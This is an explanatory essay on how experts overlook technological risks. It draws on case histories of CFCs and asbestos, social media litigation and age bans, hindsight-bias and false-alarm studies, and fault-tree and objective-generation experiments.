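The evidence is better for adults because researchers can pay them to stop using social media. In the 2018 experiment, leaving Facebook for four weeks improved well-being by 0.09 standard deviations, enough to move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. In the 2020 experiment, the gains were about 0.06 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.04 for Instagram.

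### Lawsuits

American courts took up the question while researchers were still debating it. On 25 March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harm to a young woman who said she had become addicted as a child. Campaigners welcomed the verdict, as they did one in New Mexico the day before (Common Dreams, *'Earthquake for Big Tech'*, 2026). The judge refused to overturn the $6 million award (Law360, *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*), and Meta appealed in July (Associated Press, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026).

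A much larger case, in which state attorneys general accused Meta of designing features that drove compulsive use and of misleading the public about the danger, ended in August, in the second week of trial. Meta agreed to pay at least $12.1 billion over ten years, and another $5 billion if other large platforms adopt similar protections (Washington Examiner's *Meta agrees to pay up to $17.1 billion* (2026)). The terms in California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) include a default limit of two hours a day for users under 18 and a block between midnight and 6 a.m. Only a parent can lift either restriction. Meta must also hide like counts from these users and offer them a feed without personalised ranking. The federal judge approved the deal the same day, as Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media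 Harms* reported. The deal does not resolve thousands of suits by individuals and school districts, according to EPIC's *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026).

The features are now a serious legal liability, but the cases add little to the medical evidence. A jury can decide what probably happened to one woman without learning anything about the average teenager, and a company may settle to avoid the risk of losing.

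### Age limits

Since 10 December 2025, Australia has required large platforms to take reasonable steps to keep children under 16 from having accounts. In July 2026, *Growing list of countries move to ban social media for children* (Hürriyet Daily News) counted more than 20 countries with restrictions planned or in place, five of which were already enforcing them. France's parliament passed a ban for under-15s that month (*People's Daily*, *European Countries Tighten Minors' Use of Social Media*, 2026). In September, the European Commission proposed banning accounts for children under 13 and allowing limited accounts for those aged 13 to 15 with a guardian's consent (Phoenix, *Can the EU's Planned Social Media Ban Control Children's Internet Use?*, 2026). Perrino's *The World's Growing Patchwork of Age Bans and What It Reveals* (2026) finds that governments generally prefer rules for safer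 design to complete bans.

The first results from Australia are modest. *Early days, early insights* (eSafety Commissioner, 2026) reports survey results showing that the share of children aged 10 to 15 with an account on a restricted platform fell from 52.4% before the law to 42.1% three months after it took effect. The most common reason children gave for keeping an account was that the platform had not asked their age. Most children noticed little or no change in their well-being. The share of parents unaware that their child had recently used social media rose from 23.3% to 33.3%.

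Most of the children had not stopped using social media, so the flat well-being figures may not support the sceptics. The share who used it, with or without an account, fell only from 85.9% to 81.5% (Xinhua, *Social media use among Australian under-16s falling since ban implemented*, 2026). A separate study of 408 adolescents found more than 85% of under-16s still on restricted platforms, some of them through fake or borrowed accounts (Xinhua, *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact*, 2026). Bilston, Brown and colleagues plan to follow young Australians through four rounds of surveys (*Tracking mental health and cognitive changes*, 2026), which may provide a better test if the platforms start to enforce the law.

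### Which harms are established

Incitement has the worst record of the harms missing from the two early lists. Soldiers and officials in Myanmar used Facebook to spread hatred before and during mass killings, and the company ignored warnings. No one knows how many fewer people would have died without Facebook, but even a small share of 10,000 deaths would outweigh most of the harms that ENISA's contributors listed.

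Ranking posts for engagement demonstrably keeps people online longer and, at least on Twitter, has shown them angrier political posts. Heavy Facebook use slightly lowers the average adult's mood. A minority of teenagers use social media compulsively. They have worse mental health than other teenagers, but it is uncertain which causes which.

The most popular beliefs about social media's harms have weaker support. Social media may well have made some teenagers depressed, but the evidence does not show that it caused most of the rise in teenage depression since 2010. No one has shown that ranked feeds produced America's political divisions, which were deepening long before Facebook existed, or that Russian posts decided the 2016 election. If Haidt turns out to be right about teenagers, the early experts missed a harm to millions of children, but if the sceptics are right, the task force's finding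 that a child's own difficulties matter more than the sites they use has held up well.

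## Larger collections of cases and the problem of hindsight

Four case histories are too few to establish a pattern, especially since people tend to retell the ones that make a good story. The European Environment Agency, an EU body, has published two larger collections of case histories of hazards, one in 2001 with 14 cases and one in 2013 with 20 new ones.

### Thirty-four hazards

For its first collection, the European Environment Agency chose well-known hazards, such as benzene, asbestos and CFCs, whose effects scientists understood well enough to judge how governments had handled them. Most of the authors had taken part in the events they described. Joe Farman, who wrote about CFCs, had discovered the hole in the ozone layer, and Peter Infante, who wrote about benzene, had spent years trying to reduce American workers' exposure to it. The agency disclosed this involvement to readers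 and asked the authors to be as objective as possible.

For the second collection, the European Environment Agency took advice from its scientific committee and the Collegium Ramazzini, an academy of specialists in occupational and environmental health. It asked authors seven questions instead of four and had other experts review the chapters. Some of the new cases, such as mobile phones and genetically modified crops, concerned harms that scientists still disputed.

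In most of the cases, somebody had given an early warning that governments or companies ignored. According to the European Environment Agency, American experts warned about leaded petrol in 1925, when an equally effective alcohol additive was available. In Japan, officials recognised a new disease around Minamata Bay in 1956 and attributed it to factory effluent, but the chemical company Chisso kept using the process responsible until 1968. The cause was methylmercury, which medical experts wrongly believed could not pass from a pregnant woman to her child.

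The agency's method favoured this result. The agency first asked the 2001 authors when a credible warning had appeared, so a hazard that nobody had warned about would have fitted poorly. The European Environment Agency also presents the project as an illustration of the harm done by neglecting the precautionary principle, the idea that governments should sometimes act against a serious threat before they have full proof. The environmental campaigner Nick Meynen criticises the selection for a different reason, pointing out that the first volume left out climate change to avoid controversy, although according to the second volume the evidence already justified precautions.

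The collections therefore can't show what proportion of all hazards come with a warning. The European Environment Agency accepts in its conclusions to the first volume that in some cases nobody could have foreseen the consequences. The volume's chapters on CFCs and asbestos show how much the cases can differ.

### CFCs

In 1928 Frigidaire, the refrigerator division of General Motors, asked the engineer Thomas Midgley for a refrigerant that was cheap, non-toxic and non-flammable. Midgley had already developed the lead additive for petrol. Community Alliance's *"Midge," TEL and CFCs* describes how he went through the periodic table, ruling out elements whose compounds were too poisonous or unstable, or boiled at too low a temperature. Patterns in flammability and toxicity among the remaining elements led him to fluorine. The Bureau of Mines then tested the new gas for toxicity and flammability,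 the two dangers Frigidaire had wanted to avoid.

CFCs are safe to have in a kitchen because they hardly react with anything, but for the same reason they last for decades in the air. In the early 1970s the British scientist James Lovelock detected them in the atmosphere. Sherwood Rowland, a chemist at the University of California, Irvine, knew they must react eventually and wondered what would happen to them, as he recalled in Times Higher Education's *A warm weather warning*. He and Mario Molina worked out that CFCs drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks off chlorine atoms. Each chlorine atom (Cl) then attacks ozone (O₃) in two steps:

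Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom is unchanged by the reaction and can react again, so one atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules. Tests of whether the gas poisons animals or catches fire could not have revealed this.

Some of the knowledge needed to suspect that CFCs damage ozone already existed by the early 1970s. Fears that supersonic airliners might damage the ozone layer arose in 1970 or 1971, according to the University of Leicester's *Ozone and CFC's*. IGSD's *How Montreal Protocol Applied Precautionary Principle* (2021) reports that the chemist Paul Crutzen and others warned at about the same time that nitrogen from human activities could destroy ozone. Someone who combined those warnings with Lovelock's measurements might have suspected CFCs slightly before Rowland and Molina did, but nobody could have done so in 1930.

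Governments knew about the risk after 1974 but acted on it slowly. The United States banned CFCs in aerosol cans in 1978, and the European Community agreed to voluntary limits in 1979. An international treaty, the Montreal Protocol, followed in 1987, two years after Farman and his colleagues reported their ozone measurements over Antarctica. Rowland suffered professionally for campaigning for a ban. According to the New Statesman (2012), hardly any university chemistry department invited him to speak for nearly a decade, and Lovelock called for a "bit of British caution".

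The Collaborative on Health and the Environment (2013) cites a United Nations estimate that action since 1987 will prevent 20 million skin cancers and 130 million cataracts. These figures must come from models of a world without the treaty, but even a tenth of that harm would far exceed what leaking refrigerators were likely to cause.

### Asbestos

Asbestos is a fibrous mineral that does not burn. Factories spun it into cloth and builders packed it around boilers and pipes. Large-scale mining began in Canada in 1879. In 1898 Lucy Deane, one of Britain's first women factory inspectors, reported that the dust had injured workers' lungs and that its particles looked jagged, like glass, under a microscope. Gee and Greenberg, in *Asbestos*, write that officials ignored her report and the similar ones that followed, though nobody had refuted them.

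In 1906 a British government committee considered which industrial diseases deserved compensation. Montague Murray, a London doctor, told it about a 33-year-old patient who had worked in the carding room of an asbestos factory. The man said that ten people worked there when he started and that he was the only one still alive. Murray added that the disease was now less likely because factories took more trouble over dust. The committee did not check the nine deaths and left asbestos off its list. In the same year a French inspector reported about 50 deaths among women in asbestos textile factories. By 1918 American and Canadian insurers were refusing to cover asbestos workers.

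The British government finally ordered a proper study, which appeared in 1930. Merewether and Price examined 363 workers and found asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs, in about a quarter of them, and in 66% of those who had worked with asbestos for at least 20 years. Even that figure was probably too low, because the sample excluded workers who had left through illness. New rules in 1931 required dust control in parts of the manufacturing process, but they did not protect the people who installed asbestos. Inspectors brought only two prosecutions before 1969.

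In 1938 the chairman of Turner & Newall, a large asbestos company, told shareholders that its directors had learned of the danger only in "comparatively recent years". The International Ban Asbestos Secretariat's *Thirty years on the asbestos frontline* contrasts this with the warnings of 1898 and 1906. In 1955 the epidemiologist Richard Doll found that workers exposed for 20 years or more at the company's Rochdale factory had ten times the normal risk of lung cancer, and the directors tried to stop him from publishing.

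Mesothelioma, a rare cancer, was more of a surprise. In 1960, doctors in South Africa reported that 45 of 47 people with the disease had been near asbestos, some as children playing on mine waste. A few months' exposure seemed to be enough to cause the cancer, which took about 40 years to appear. British rules issued in 1969 still took no account of cancer, and Britain did not ban all asbestos until 1999.

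Gee and Greenberg give one reason why the reassurance lasted so long. Dust levels kept falling, so a company could always say that conditions had improved and were now safe. Nobody could prove otherwise for another 20 to 40 years, and by then conditions had improved again. Visitors to the factories also met healthy pensioners but not the workers who had died.

When Gee and Greenberg wrote in 2001, asbestos was killing about 3,000 people a year in Britain, and researchers expected it to kill 250,000 to 400,000 in western Europe over the next 35 years. Asbestos had also prevented fires, and in 1967 *The Lancet* argued that it could save more lives than it endangered. That argument now looks badly wrong, particularly because substitutes existed for most uses by the 1970s and for some by the 1940s. A Dutch study for Greenpeace estimated that if the Netherlands had banned asbestos in 1965 instead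 of 1993, about 34,000 of its 52,600 expected victims would have been spared.

Asbestosis was a neglected risk for three decades. Mesothelioma was an unknown risk for most of that period and for some time afterwards, but stricter dust control to prevent asbestosis would also have prevented many of the cancers.

### Fischhoff's hindsight experiments

Lucy Deane's 1898 report is alarming to read today, but at the time it was part of a long annual volume in which she described asbestos as one of four dusty trades. Hindsight bias is the tendency to judge a known outcome as more foreseeable than it was. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff measured it in 1975 in experiments reprinted as *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003).

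Fischhoff had Israeli students read about 150 words on an unfamiliar event and give a probability for each of four outcomes. One event was a war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Some students read only the description. Others also read a sentence saying how the war ended. Fischhoff gave different groups different endings, so most of the endings were false.

| Outcome | Average probability from students told nothing | Average probability from students told this had happened |
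|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Across all the events, telling students an outcome raised the probability they gave it by an average of 10.8 percentage points. In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked students to answer as if they did not know what had happened, and the rise was still 9.2 points. When he asked others to guess the answers of students who had not known the outcome, the rise was 8.7 points.

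Being told an outcome also changed which facts seemed important to the students, who rated each sentence of the description on a seven-point scale. Students told of a British victory gave the sentence saying that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses" an average of 5.8, compared with 4.3 from those told no outcome and 4.1 from those told of a Gurkha victory. A historian looking through old factory reports for the origins of a disaster is likely to be influenced in the same way.

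Later research suggests the bias is usually modest. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) combined 95 studies and found an average effect of 0.39 standard deviations, enough to move a judgement from the 50th percentile to about the 65th. *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991), an earlier analysis of 122 studies, found a correlation of 0.17, which is about the same size of effect.

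Replications of Fischhoff's second experiment have had mixed results. Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, tested 890 people and found an effect of 0.60 standard deviations. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, tested 431 Brazilians and found no significant difference between the groups. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, a record of replications, lists another failed replication from 2024, but its topic and wording are so similar to those of the Brazilian study that it may describe the same data.

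Dated records show that Deane wrote her report and that the 1906 committee heard about the nine deaths, so these warnings are not a product of hindsight. But hindsight can make them seem more convincing than they were at the time. One way to check is to find out how many warnings that sounded equally convincing turned out to be wrong.

### False alarms

A false alarm is a predicted harm that led to precautions and later proved not to be real. The European Environment Agency wanted to include false alarms in its 2001 collection and invited industry representatives to suggest some. They pointed the agency to an American list of about 25 health scares. When it asked for the strongest half-dozen, the representatives did not think the examples were robust enough to submit.

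The 2013 collection includes Hansen and Tickner's chapter *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, which builds on *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007). The researchers collected 88 cases that various writers had called false alarms. They accepted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had acted and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" (67% or more) that the suspected risk was not real.

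Hansen and Tickner reviewed 88 supposed false alarms and judged that four were false alarms that regulators had acted on: an American label warning that the sweetener saccharin might cause cancer, restrictions on irradiated food, extra planting against a maize disease that did not return, and the swine flu vaccination campaign of 1976. They judged that about a third of the 88 were real risks, such as acid rain. In another third, including mobile phones, the evidence was still unsettled. In most of the other cases, regulators never acted on the alarm, or the product did not cause one feared harm but did other damage.

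The swine flu campaign shows that a false alarm can be a reasonable mistake. In January 1976 twelve soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, fell ill, and one died. The virus resembled the one behind the 1918 pandemic, and in the experts' experience a new strain had always led to a major epidemic. In 1957 most of the vaccine had arrived too late, and about 70,000 Americans had died. President Ford therefore set aside $135 million to vaccinate the whole country. About 40 million people were vaccinated, some died as a result of the campaign, and the epidemic never came. One adviser had suggested making the vaccine but storing it until the signs of a pandemic were clearer, which would have avoided most of the harm.

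Critics think four is too low. *Regulatory False Positives* (Cox, 2007) welcomed the attempt to count but objected that the researchers had called many highly uncertain risks "real" without evidence of harm. An article published by Cambridge Network complained that the level of confidence was the researchers' subjective judgement and that the definition excluded alarms that did not lead to regulation.

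The scare over the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine supports the second complaint. Hansen and Tickner did not count it because no government restricted the vaccine. But frightened parents took a precaution by refusing it for their children, and large studies found no link with autism, so the scare was a false alarm in the sense used here. Hansen and Tickner's treatment of nuclear power is also incomplete. They defended the halt in building American reactors by pointing to accidents, cost and waste, but did not weigh the deaths from burning coal instead.

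The four false alarms are under 5% of the 88 cases, but many of the 88 were undecided or never led to regulation. Among the cases that Hansen and Tickner classed as either real risks or false alarms, about one in eight was a false alarm. That share can't be taken as the error rate for warnings in general, because the list came largely from writers looking for examples of overreaction. The count is decent evidence that regulators are seldom proved wrong after acting, but much weaker evidence of how often an official in 1906 should have believed a doctor whose evidence was one patient.

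The sociologist Allan Mazur used a better design for that question. He sorted 31 health warnings from the 1950s and 1960s, on subjects from fluoridation to birth control pills, into true and false ones. He then looked for features that people could have noticed at the start, such as who first raised the alarm and what biases the warning's main supporters had.

### Why missed harms dominate the record

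Successful precautions also distort the record, and would do so even if historians had no hindsight bias. Suppose a new technology could cause ten equally serious harms, each with a 30% chance of occurring if everyone ignores it. Experts flag seven at random, and precautions cut the risk of each flagged harm to 5%.

Flagged harms expected: 7 × 0.05 = 0.35

Unflagged harms expected: 3 × 0.30 = 0.90

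On average, 1.25 harms will happen, and the experts will have missed 0.90 of them, or 72%. A historian who looked only at the harms that happened would conclude that the experts had overlooked most of the dangers, when they had caught 70% of them.

The result depends on how many harms the experts flag and how well the precautions work:

| Harms flagged out of ten | Risk of each flagged harm after precautions | Share of realised harms that experts had missed |
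|---|---|---|
| 7 | 5% | 72% |
| 7 | 15% | 46% |
| 7 | 30% (precautions do nothing) | 30% |
| 9 | 5% | 40% |

If experts flag a fraction *f* of the harms, and precautions reduce the flagged risks to a fraction *r* of their original level, then the share of the remaining harm that the experts missed is (1 − *f*) / (1 − *f* + *fr*). More effective precautions lower *r*, which raises this share and makes the experts look worse.

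Real experts probably do better than random and flag the more likely harms first. Suppose the seven harms they flagged each had a 40% chance of happening if ignored, and the three they missed each had a 10% chance. If precautions again removed five-sixths of the risk from the flagged harms, the experts would still have missed about 39% of the harms that happened.

This argument applies only where people took precautions. It may help explain why refrigerant poisoning now looks trivial compared with the damage to the ozone layer, but it does not excuse the neglect of asbestos. Inspectors and doctors warned of the danger from asbestos, and the government did almost nothing for thirty years.

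Missed harms are evidence of expert bias only if they are alike in kind and differ from the harms the experts listed. Counting them cannot show bias, because experts who flagged harms at random would also miss some, though these would be a random mixture.

### Six technologies compared

The agency's 34 cases are a poor test of this because an environmental agency would naturally collect cases of pollution. Many of them involve slow poisoning by a product that people used as intended. CFCs, asbestos and the four technologies described earlier are more varied. The table compares them by route of harm (accident, attack or ordinary use).

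| Assessment | Main harms listed, and their route | Missing harm | Kind of omission | Route of the missing harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs, 1930 | Poisoning and explosion, by accident | Damage to the ozone layer | Unknown | Ordinary use |
| Asbestos, 1906 | None | Asbestosis | Neglected | Ordinary use |
| Asbestos, 1930 | Asbestosis, from ordinary use | Mesothelioma | Unknown | Ordinary use |
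| Recombinant DNA, 1975 | Infection, by accident | Biological weapons | Excluded | Attack |
| | | Harm from altering human genes | Excluded | Ordinary use |
| Nuclear power, 1975 | Radiation, by accident | Deaths from evacuation, and lasting fear | Neglected | Response to an accident |
| | | Smoke from coal burned instead | Neglected | Ordinary use of the alternative |
| Nanotechnology, 2004 | Inhaled particles, from ordinary use | None known so far | | |
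| Social media, 2007–08 | Bullying, fraud and exploitation, by attack | Incitement to mass killing | Neglected | Attack |
| | | Compulsive use and low mood | Neglected | Ordinary use |
| | | Effects of ranking posts for engagement | Unknown | Ordinary use |

Seven of the ten missing harms came from ordinary use, compared with two of the six groups of listed harms. One would expect such a difference if experts concentrated on accidents and attackers. But with so few cases, a gap at least this wide would appear by chance about 18% of the time, even if the way a harm arose had no effect on whether experts listed it.

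The numbers also depend on debatable choices, such as treating gene therapy as ordinary use or giving social media three rows. The harms that assessments left out differ greatly in size, from coal smoke, which has killed millions, to genetically engineered weapons, which are not known to have killed anyone.

The table gives somewhat better support to a different pattern, in which most omissions were failures to include a known risk or act on it. Someone had already described seven of the ten missing harms when the experts made their assessments. Hindsight could inflate that figure too, since old warnings are easier to find when one knows what to look for.

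## Controlled experiments on what people fail to list

Nobody knows for certain what a complete list of a new technology's risks would have included. Psychologists avoid this problem by taking a nearly complete list for a familiar subject, deleting part of it and asking people how much is missing. Because the researchers choose the deletions in advance, hindsight bias cannot explain the results.

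### A car that will not start

In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, who had run the hindsight experiments, worked with Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein to draw a fault tree for a car that fails to start. It had six named branches, such as the battery and the fuel system, each with detailed causes. For example, cold weather or lights left on might weaken the battery. A seventh branch was labelled "all other problems".

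*Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) reprints the instructions for the fault-tree experiment. People imagined 100 trips delayed because the car failed to start, and estimated how many of the delays each branch of the tree caused. Some saw the full tree and others saw it with three branches removed. Both groups read that the named categories "probably don't cover all possibilities", so neither had reason to think its list was complete.

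The researchers tested college students and then professional mechanics, who had about 15 years' experience on average. The figures are average percentages of starting failures:

| Branch | Students, full tree (93 people) | Students, short tree A (29) | Students, short tree B (26) | Mechanics, full tree (13) | Mechanics, short tree A (16) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4 | 43.2 | removed | 41.0 | 48.3 |
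| Starting system | 19.5 | removed | 35.7 | 10.8 | removed |
| Fuel system | 19.3 | 30.9 | removed | 9.6 | 22.9 |
| Ignition system | 14.4 | removed | 34.3 | 24.8 | removed |
| Other engine problems | 7.6 | 11.6 | removed | 5.1 | 7.3 |
| Mischief | 5.1 | removed | 7.3 | 2.5 | removed |
| All other problems | 7.8 | 14.0 | 22.7 | 6.0 | 21.5 |
| *Where "all other problems" should have been* | | *46.8* | *61.1* | | *44.1* |

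One measure of the error is the share transferred, which is the rise in "all other problems" divided by the weight of the removed branches. In an invented example, people who see a full tree blame the battery for 40% of failures, fuel for 30%, ignition for 20% and all other problems for 10%. If the researcher removes fuel and ignition, "all other problems" should rise by 50 points, to 60%. If people instead put it at 25%, the share transferred is (25 − 10) / 50 = 30%.

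In the real experiment, the students transferred 16% of the missing weight on tree A and 28% on tree B. The mechanics transferred 41% on tree A, which raised their "other" category to 21.5 instead of 44.1. People who retell the experiment often say that the mechanics adjusted by about half, which is true of the level the category reached but not of how much it rose. Both groups gave most of the missing weight to the branches they could still see.

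Slovic and his colleagues described the mechanics as almost as insensitive to the deletions as ordinary people. That seems harsh, since the mechanics transferred more than twice as much as students who saw the same tree. With only 29 mechanics, however, the size of the gap is uncertain.

The "correct" figures in the last row come from the people who saw the full tree, and the researchers did not compare them with repair records. The experiment therefore shows that estimates depend heavily on the diagram, but it can't show which diagram produces better estimates.

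A second study repeated the result and found that people who saw a short tree also thought failures to start were less likely overall. According to the abstract of the original paper, reprinted in *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 2012), adding detail to the branches had little effect. Splitting one branch into two, however, made that type of problem seem more important. An engineer who draws three branches for pump failures and one for human error may therefore unintentionally shift readers' attention towards pumps.

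In 1988 Laurette Dubé-Rioux and Edward Russo tested hospitality managers using a fault tree of reasons a restaurant might fail. The managers also gave too little weight to causes missing from the tree, so the effect is not limited to cars.

### Why "all other problems" stays too small

Psychologists have proposed several explanations, including availability, the tendency to judge something as common if examples come easily to mind. A branch labelled "ignition" reminds people of ignition faults, but "all other problems" doesn't bring any particular fault to mind.

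Slovic and colleagues had found signs of availability when they asked students and members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, how many people died each year from 41 causes. The participants thought homicide killed about as many Americans as strokes, which killed about 11 times as many. They tended to overestimate deaths from dramatic causes and underestimate deaths from undramatic causes that kill one person at a time. Two newspapers showed much the same bias. They ran about three times as many articles on homicide as on deaths from disease, though they may have been following their readers' interests as well as shaping them. If risk assessors share this bias, they would tend to miss slow harms from ordinary use. But the participants were not specialists in these causes, and a doctor who treats strokes would presumably have done better.

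A second possible explanation is ambiguity. Someone who thinks of a corroded cable may count it under "battery" because the diagram no longer has a starting-system branch. A third is credibility, since people may assume that whoever drew the diagram included everything important.

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested all three explanations. They varied how credible the cover story was, and separately observed which causes people could think of and how people sorted causes into categories. Availability accounted for much of the problem, ambiguity added to it, and credibility explained none of it. Credibility could still matter more outside the laboratory, because an official safety report carries more authority than the materials in a psychology experiment.

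*Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis* (2005), by Craig Fox and Robert Clemen, offers a different account, in which people begin by dividing the probability equally among the categories they are shown, then adjust too little for what they know. Each branch would start at about 14% if there were seven, and at 25% if there were four. The bias was weaker in people who knew more about the subject, but even leading experts in decision analysis showed it.

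Equal division can't fully explain the car experiment, though. Someone who started "all other problems" at 25% and then allowed for three missing branches should usually have ended above 25%, but students ended at 14% and 23%. Something else, such as availability, must have lowered their estimates.

In the first of four experiments in *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* (2000), by Chezy Ofir, people who knew more about the subject were less biased in judging what was missing from a list, but they still did not adjust fully. In another experiment, people asked for more causes of failure gave less weight to "all other problems" than people asked for fewer, apparently because they took the difficulty of thinking of many causes as a sign that few others existed. Later experiments suggested that people with less knowledge rely on how easily causes come to mind, while people with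 more knowledge rely on the causes themselves. So asking a team of newcomers for as many extra risks as possible could make them more confident that they had found everything.

### Support theory

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler put these effects into a general theory of probability judgement in *Support Theory* (1994). They proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can seem to have different chances. If H is one hypothesis and A the alternative, the judged probability of H is

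P(H, A) = s(H) / [s(H) + s(A)]

where s is the "support" for a description, meaning the strength of the evidence that comes to mind when a person reads it.

Unpacking a description means naming some of the cases it covers. The theory assumes that this usually increases support, because it reminds people of cases they had forgotten or makes the named cases more vivid. Suppose a patient taking a new drug feels ill, and a doctor judges whether the cause is a side effect printed on the label (support 8) or "some other side effect" (support 2). The judged probability of another side effect is 2 / (2 + 8) = 20%. Somebody then rewrites the second option as "disturbed sleep, a skin reaction, a clash with another medicine, or some other side effect", and its support rises to 4. The probability becomes 4 / (4 + 8) = 33%, although the doctor has learned nothing new about the patient.

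In the car experiment, some students saw the starting system, ignition and mischief listed separately, and gave these three and "all other problems" a total of 47%. Other students saw a list without those three categories, so "all other problems" covered them too, but these students gave it 14%.

Tversky and Koehler also found that people's estimates for the parts of an event tend to add up to more than their estimate for the whole, and that this happens more with probabilities than with frequencies. Fischhoff's team asked about frequencies (how many delays out of 100), so the same people might have been even less consistent if asked for probabilities.

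Unpacking doesn't necessarily make an estimate more accurate. A campaigner could make almost any technology look dangerous by listing forty ways it might fail, and an engineer could make it look safe by listing only three. Unpacking can also lower an estimate. Sloman and colleagues (2004) found that people judged death from "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis or any other disease" *less* likely than death from "disease", apparently because the unusual examples drew attention away from heart disease and cancer. A catch-all category might therefore look smaller with a few poorly chosen examples than with none.

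### From car repair to new technologies

Most of the reasons a car fails to start were well known in 1978, so the researchers could draw a nearly complete fault tree and remove branches from it. No comparably complete tree exists for a technology in its first few years, so the experiment can't be used to calculate how much an assessment of gene editing, for example, has left out.

The experiment does give some reason to distrust a reader's sense that a list is nearly complete. That applies to regulators, who often judge a list someone else has written, and to the reviewers who worried that nobody could prove the *Reactor Safety Study*'s fault trees complete. Assessors might do worse than the mechanics because no one has fifteen years' experience of a new technology, but they might also do better because they can spend months on the work and critics have a motive to look for gaps.

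The experiments concern causes that people already know about or could easily think of, such as the ignition problems that students forgot to list. Prompting would not have led a refrigeration engineer in 1930 to the chemistry of the ozone layer. The experiments also don't explain deliberate exclusions, such as the decision at Asilomar not to discuss biological weapons. The closest parallel to the experiments in the case histories may be the deaths from evacuation that Rasmussen's team left out.

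Slovic and colleagues cite a test closer to professional work, in which Hynes and Vanmarcke (1976) asked seven internationally known engineers how high an embankment could be before the clay under it gave way. Each engineer gave a range meant to have a 50% chance of containing the true height. None of the seven ranges contained it. If the ranges had been as reliable as intended and the errors independent, this would have happened less than 1% of the time. But all seven engineers judged the same embankment, so they may have shared one mistake. The result is evidence that experts can be overconfident on a problem within their field, though the engineers were estimating a quantity and did not have to think of missing causes.

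### Forgetting one's own objectives

Fault-tree experiments test whether people notice gaps in a list someone else has written. A group of business researchers has studied how people write their own lists, by asking them what they want from an important decision. These lists contain objectives rather than risks, but a choice could turn out badly by failing to meet any one of them.

In *Generating Objectives* (2008), Bond, Carlson and Keeney asked 62 MBA students to list everything that mattered in choosing where to study. The students then ticked the objectives they considered relevant on a list of 28 and marked those they had already written. On average they ticked 13.6 objectives, of which they had thought of only 6.0 unaided. About 71% had missed at least one of their own five most important objectives.

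Students might have exaggerated the importance of the objectives they had come up with themselves, so the researchers waited a week before asking a second group of 70 for rankings. This time 35% had missed the objective they ranked first.

In a third study, 28 students who were applying for summer internships had a week to think about what they wanted from one. Even with the extra time, they failed to list an average of 7.9 of the 14.8 objectives they later ticked. They rated the missed objectives nearly as important as the ones they had listed, with an average of 6.8 out of 9 compared with 7.4.

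Some of these omissions may not be real. A printed list makes it easy to tick anything that sounds sensible, and "is enjoyable to do" would appeal to almost anyone choosing a job. To check that students were paying attention, the researchers added an invented objective to the internship ratings, and it scored only 2.9. That suggests the students did not rate everything highly, but the invented objective was not on the list they had ticked, so its low score can't rule out careless ticking. Students who matched their own objectives to the list too generously would have had the opposite effect, hiding real omissions. One student counted "provides an enjoyable environment" as having already covered making professional contacts.

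### Categories, second attempts and imagined failures

Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010), in *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives*, asked 94 students why they had missed so many of their objectives when choosing a poster. About half said they had thought too narrowly, and about a third said they had not thought hard enough.

The researchers also looked for narrow thinking in their earlier data. They sorted the objectives into four categories and ranked the categories for each student by how many objectives the student had thought of. In the first study, students listed an average of 2.6 objectives in their fullest category and 0.6 in their emptiest. The researchers took this as strong evidence that people miss whole categories, but ranking the categories this way creates a gap even if people forget at random, and chance could explain almost the entire gap in this study. If a student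 has 14 relevant objectives spread evenly over four categories and thinks of six at random, the fullest category will contain about 2.5 of them on average and the emptiest about 0.6.

Better evidence comes from giving people the categories. Twenty doctoral students listed their objectives for a dissertation topic, then had a second attempt with headings such as "personal objectives after graduating". The second attempt increased the number of relevant objectives they had found by about 30%, and the added ones were about as important as the first. The students might have improved without the headings, simply because they had another chance, so the next experiment compared different instructions on a single attempt:

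| Instructions to MBA students | Objectives listed on average |
|---|---|
| Blank lines only | 9.2 |
| Five category headings | 12.7 |
| Four examples to start with | 10.5, after adjusting for the examples supplied |

The headings raised the number by 38%. The small gain from examples was not statistically significant. Three of the four examples concerned rankings or reputation, so they may have steered students towards those subjects. In a third experiment, challenging people to add more objectives also helped if it came with a warning that important ones were missing.

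Headings can help someone assess a new technology without knowing the specific harms in advance. "Harms from ordinary use" or "harms to people who never chose to use it" might prompt useful ideas about almost any product. But researchers who already knew what a good list looked like wrote the headings for the business students, while an assessor of a new technology has to think of headings without that help.

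Another popular exercise is the premortem, in which a team imagines that its plan has already failed and writes down why. The psychologist Gary Klein, who popularised it in the *Harvard Business Review* in 2007, wrote that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30% better at correctly identifying the reasons for future outcomes. In the experiments he cited, by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington (1989), people gave longer explanations of an event when told it was certain to happen or had happened, but the researchers had no way to check whether the reasons were correct. Setting the event in the past instead of the future made little difference by itself.

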